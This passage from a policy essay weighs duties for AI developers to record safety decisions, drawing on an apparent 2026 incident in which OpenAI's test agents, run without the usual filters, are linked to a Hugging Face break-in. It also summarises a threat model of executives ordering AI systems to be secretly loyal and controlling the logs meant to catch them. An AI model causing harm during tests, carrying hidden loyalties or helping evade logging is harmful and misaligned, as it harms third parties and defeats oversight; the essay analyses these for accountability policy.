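Audits are also slow. Companies usually review high-risk areas once a year, and even a rapid unscheduled review takes six to eight weeks. The Hugging Face break-in ended only 16 days after OpenAI's June alert, so an audit could not have stopped it. A later audit could have shown whether on-call staff kept dismissing alerts, or whether managers kept overruling the same team.

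### Whether people would decide better

Laboratory experiments and the Federal Reserve's transcripts give some evidence that people decide more carefully when they expect someone to read the record, but they also suggest that people conform when they know what that reader wants. Nobody has tested either effect on AI developers.

The Australian papers contain one small example of the effect. On 19 September someone in the minister's office suggested informing Australia's AI Safety Institute about the Medicare breach, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Expecting that question gave the official a reason to involve experts sooner, though it is a little discouraging that the stated reason was how the date would look later.

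People who fear blame may also choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of surgeons, who can keep their death rates low by refusing to operate on very ill patients. At an AI company, the easiest choice to defend will often be stopping a run, which is usually good for safety. But it could also be following the written procedure exactly when something happens that the procedure doesn't cover.

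Judging the process behind a decision instead of its outcome helps, but Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that it reduces this problem without removing it.

### When insiders control the log

A separate argument for logs doesn't depend on improving anyone's judgement. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about leaders who might deliberately misuse AI to seize political power. It concerns AI far more capable than anything available when it was written.

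Coups have needed help from many people, any of whom could refuse or warn others. If AI systems did the work instead, a chief executive could order them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and no other human would have to know. At present, a dangerous instruction usually passes through an employee who can remember it. When someone types it straight into an AI system, the log may be the only evidence of it.

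Forethought's paper recommends that companies log how their own staff use AI and review the logs for suspicious patterns in light of each person's job. A single session may look harmless. For example, somebody searching a military network for weaknesses could be preparing to repair it or to attack it. The paper describes senior executives as the most serious threat because they have the most access or can demand it.

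These executives may also control the log. A chief executive who can switch it off, exempt his own account or choose the reviewers has little to fear from it. The log could also help him, since a clean one would reassure everyone else, and he could use it to find out which employees were looking into his conduct.

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, so it tries to prevent any one person from doing so quietly. Models without safeguards would run only through a system that logs their use or with permission from several people. Different teams would control different stages of development. The company would also share information about its AI use with outside auditors, government officials and legislators from all the major parties. Whistleblowers would have legal protection as a failsafe.

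Requiring permission from several people is a weak check if the chief executive can dismiss all of them, so at least one should be someone the chief executive can't remove. An outside body should also receive the log as it grows and treat any gap as a warning sign. A determined leader could still defy everyone openly. Forethought replies that leaders may consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. That is plausible but speculative, and the argument as a whole rests on reasoning about future systems, whereas the argument from accidents is supported by a real incident.

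### What the duty would cost

The most visible drawback of record-keeping is delay. Staff can stop a run first and write it up afterwards, so the delay falls mainly on approvals, waivers and restarts. If a careful record takes twenty minutes, the delay is minor for one dangerous test but substantial across a thousand routine ones. For comparison, OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data for past misbehaviour, according to Information Age. Decision records wouldn't have avoided most of that expense, because the review is meant to find things that agents did.

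A more troubling drawback is that records may lead people to blame junior staff. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. A camera inside the car had filmed the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looking down shortly before the crash. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and American crash investigators criticised how it managed safety. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

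The person with the most detailed record of her conduct took most of the legal blame. A recording duty could repeat this at an AI company if it applied only to on-call engineers. Requiring a named senior person to sign the decision to have one engineer watch a thousand agents could help correct this. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a name on a record should keep committees from obscuring who made a decision, without making one person responsible for a whole institution's failure.

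Records also create legal exposure. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week as the FTC's subpoenas, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A company lawyer who expects more lawsuits may well tell engineers to write as little as possible. American courts generally refuse to treat repairs after an accident as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. A legislature could likewise provide that an objection in a record does not by itself prove fault. If it kept the records out of court completely, though, injured people would lose some of their best evidence.

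Record-keeping is harder for small firms because much of the cost is fixed. A company with 30 employees needs a secure archive and an independent reader just as a company with 5,000 does. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest rules that depend on a model's capability, along with supervisory services that small developers could share. They concede that large companies would keep an advantage. A capability cut-off would exempt most small firms, but it would still cover one that adapts a powerful open model and removes its safeguards, as it probably should.

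### Other ways to hold developers accountable

A legislature could spend its effort on other measures instead, and some of them work reasonably well without decision records.

| Measure | What it can do without decision records | What the records would add |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Let an employee who knows about a danger report it safely | Support for the employee's account, and a lead when nobody speaks up |
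| Embedded evaluators | Test models and read agents' transcripts | Who approved a test or waived a safeguard, and why |
| Liability for carelessness | Compensate victims who can prove carelessness from messages and testimony | Direct evidence of what the company knew when it went ahead |
| Strict liability | Compensate victims who can prove that the company's AI caused the damage | Very little |

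Much of what the public knows about the warnings inside OpenAI came from whistleblowers. Protecting them costs little and needs no archive, but it works only if somebody knows about the danger and is brave enough to report it. Even then, the company can always answer that the employee misunderstood, and a record helps to settle that dispute.

Embedded evaluators need records most when they investigate people. They can measure a model's hacking ability without knowing who ordered the test. But under the terms Apollo Research accepted in November, its staff would have trouble publishing an approval they had learned about only from an employee.

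The legal standard determines which records a liability claim needs. If Hugging Face had to prove that OpenAI was careless, the reasons for the July restart would be central to its case. Under strict liability, OpenAI would have to pay for the damage however careful it had been, so technical logs linking its agents to the break-in would be enough. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suggested something close to strict liability in September. According to The News International, he thought developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks should be liable for any harm.

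Strict liability would give companies a reason to prevent accidents even if no one read their files. A company might voluntarily keep decision records to find out which managers were costing it money. The weakness of strict liability is that companies pay only after the harm. A company can't fully pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets, and payment can't compensate victims who have died.

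### A broad duty or a narrow one

A broad duty would require developers to record every safety-relevant instruction, while a narrow one would cover only waivers, overridden objections and decisions to resume work after a stop. The events at OpenAI in 2026 are useful for comparing the two.

| Decision | Recorded under a broad duty? | Recorded under a narrow duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Running ExploitGym without the usual filters | Yes | Only if a rule required the filters |
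| Taking no action on the message board in late May | Only if the duty also has observable triggers | No |
| Letting the run continue after the alert of 27 June | Yes | No |
| Telling two worried employees that tests had to go ahead quickly | Yes | Yes |
| Taking the damaged service offline on 5 July | Yes | No |
| Restarting the tests on 7 July | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting until September to tell the Australian government | No | No |

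The narrow duty would have covered two of the most important decisions but missed the June decision to continue the run. Nobody had stopped that run, so there was no decision to resume it, and there is no public sign that anyone objected. This gap is serious because it rewards a company for never stopping a run. Adding a fourth category, decisions to continue after a defined alert, would close it. Neither version would cover the delay in telling Australia, because that delay did not change how OpenAI handled a model. A deadline for reporting incidents would address it better.

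The narrow duty, which covers only waivers, overridden objections, restarts and decisions to continue after an alert, would take much less staff time than a duty to record every safety-relevant decision. Suppose a large developer makes 1,000 safety-relevant decisions a day, 30 of them in those categories, and each record takes twenty minutes. The broad duty would take about 333 hours a day, the work of roughly 42 full-time employees, and the narrow one would take 10 hours. These numbers are guesses, but the number of records also affects how well people write and check them. An auditor can read 30 records a day properly, and people who fill in 1,000 forms are likely to start copying yesterday's answers.

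A narrow duty is easier to avoid. A company that has to record every waiver of a safety rule can loosen the rule so that it no longer needs waivers, much as xAI's framework committed the company only to what it "may" do. The duty should treat any weakening of a safety rule as a waiver. Managers might also talk an employee out of an objection before it had to be recorded, which an auditor could detect by interviewing staff.

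Rosenbacke and colleagues offer some support for starting with a narrow duty. They collected fifty older safeguards, from quarantine to the product recall, and found that almost every one began as a single rule at a single point and later expanded. They chose the examples themselves, so this is weak evidence about how reform usually succeeds. But a narrow duty is also practical, because a legislature can widen it after seeing what the first year's records leave out.
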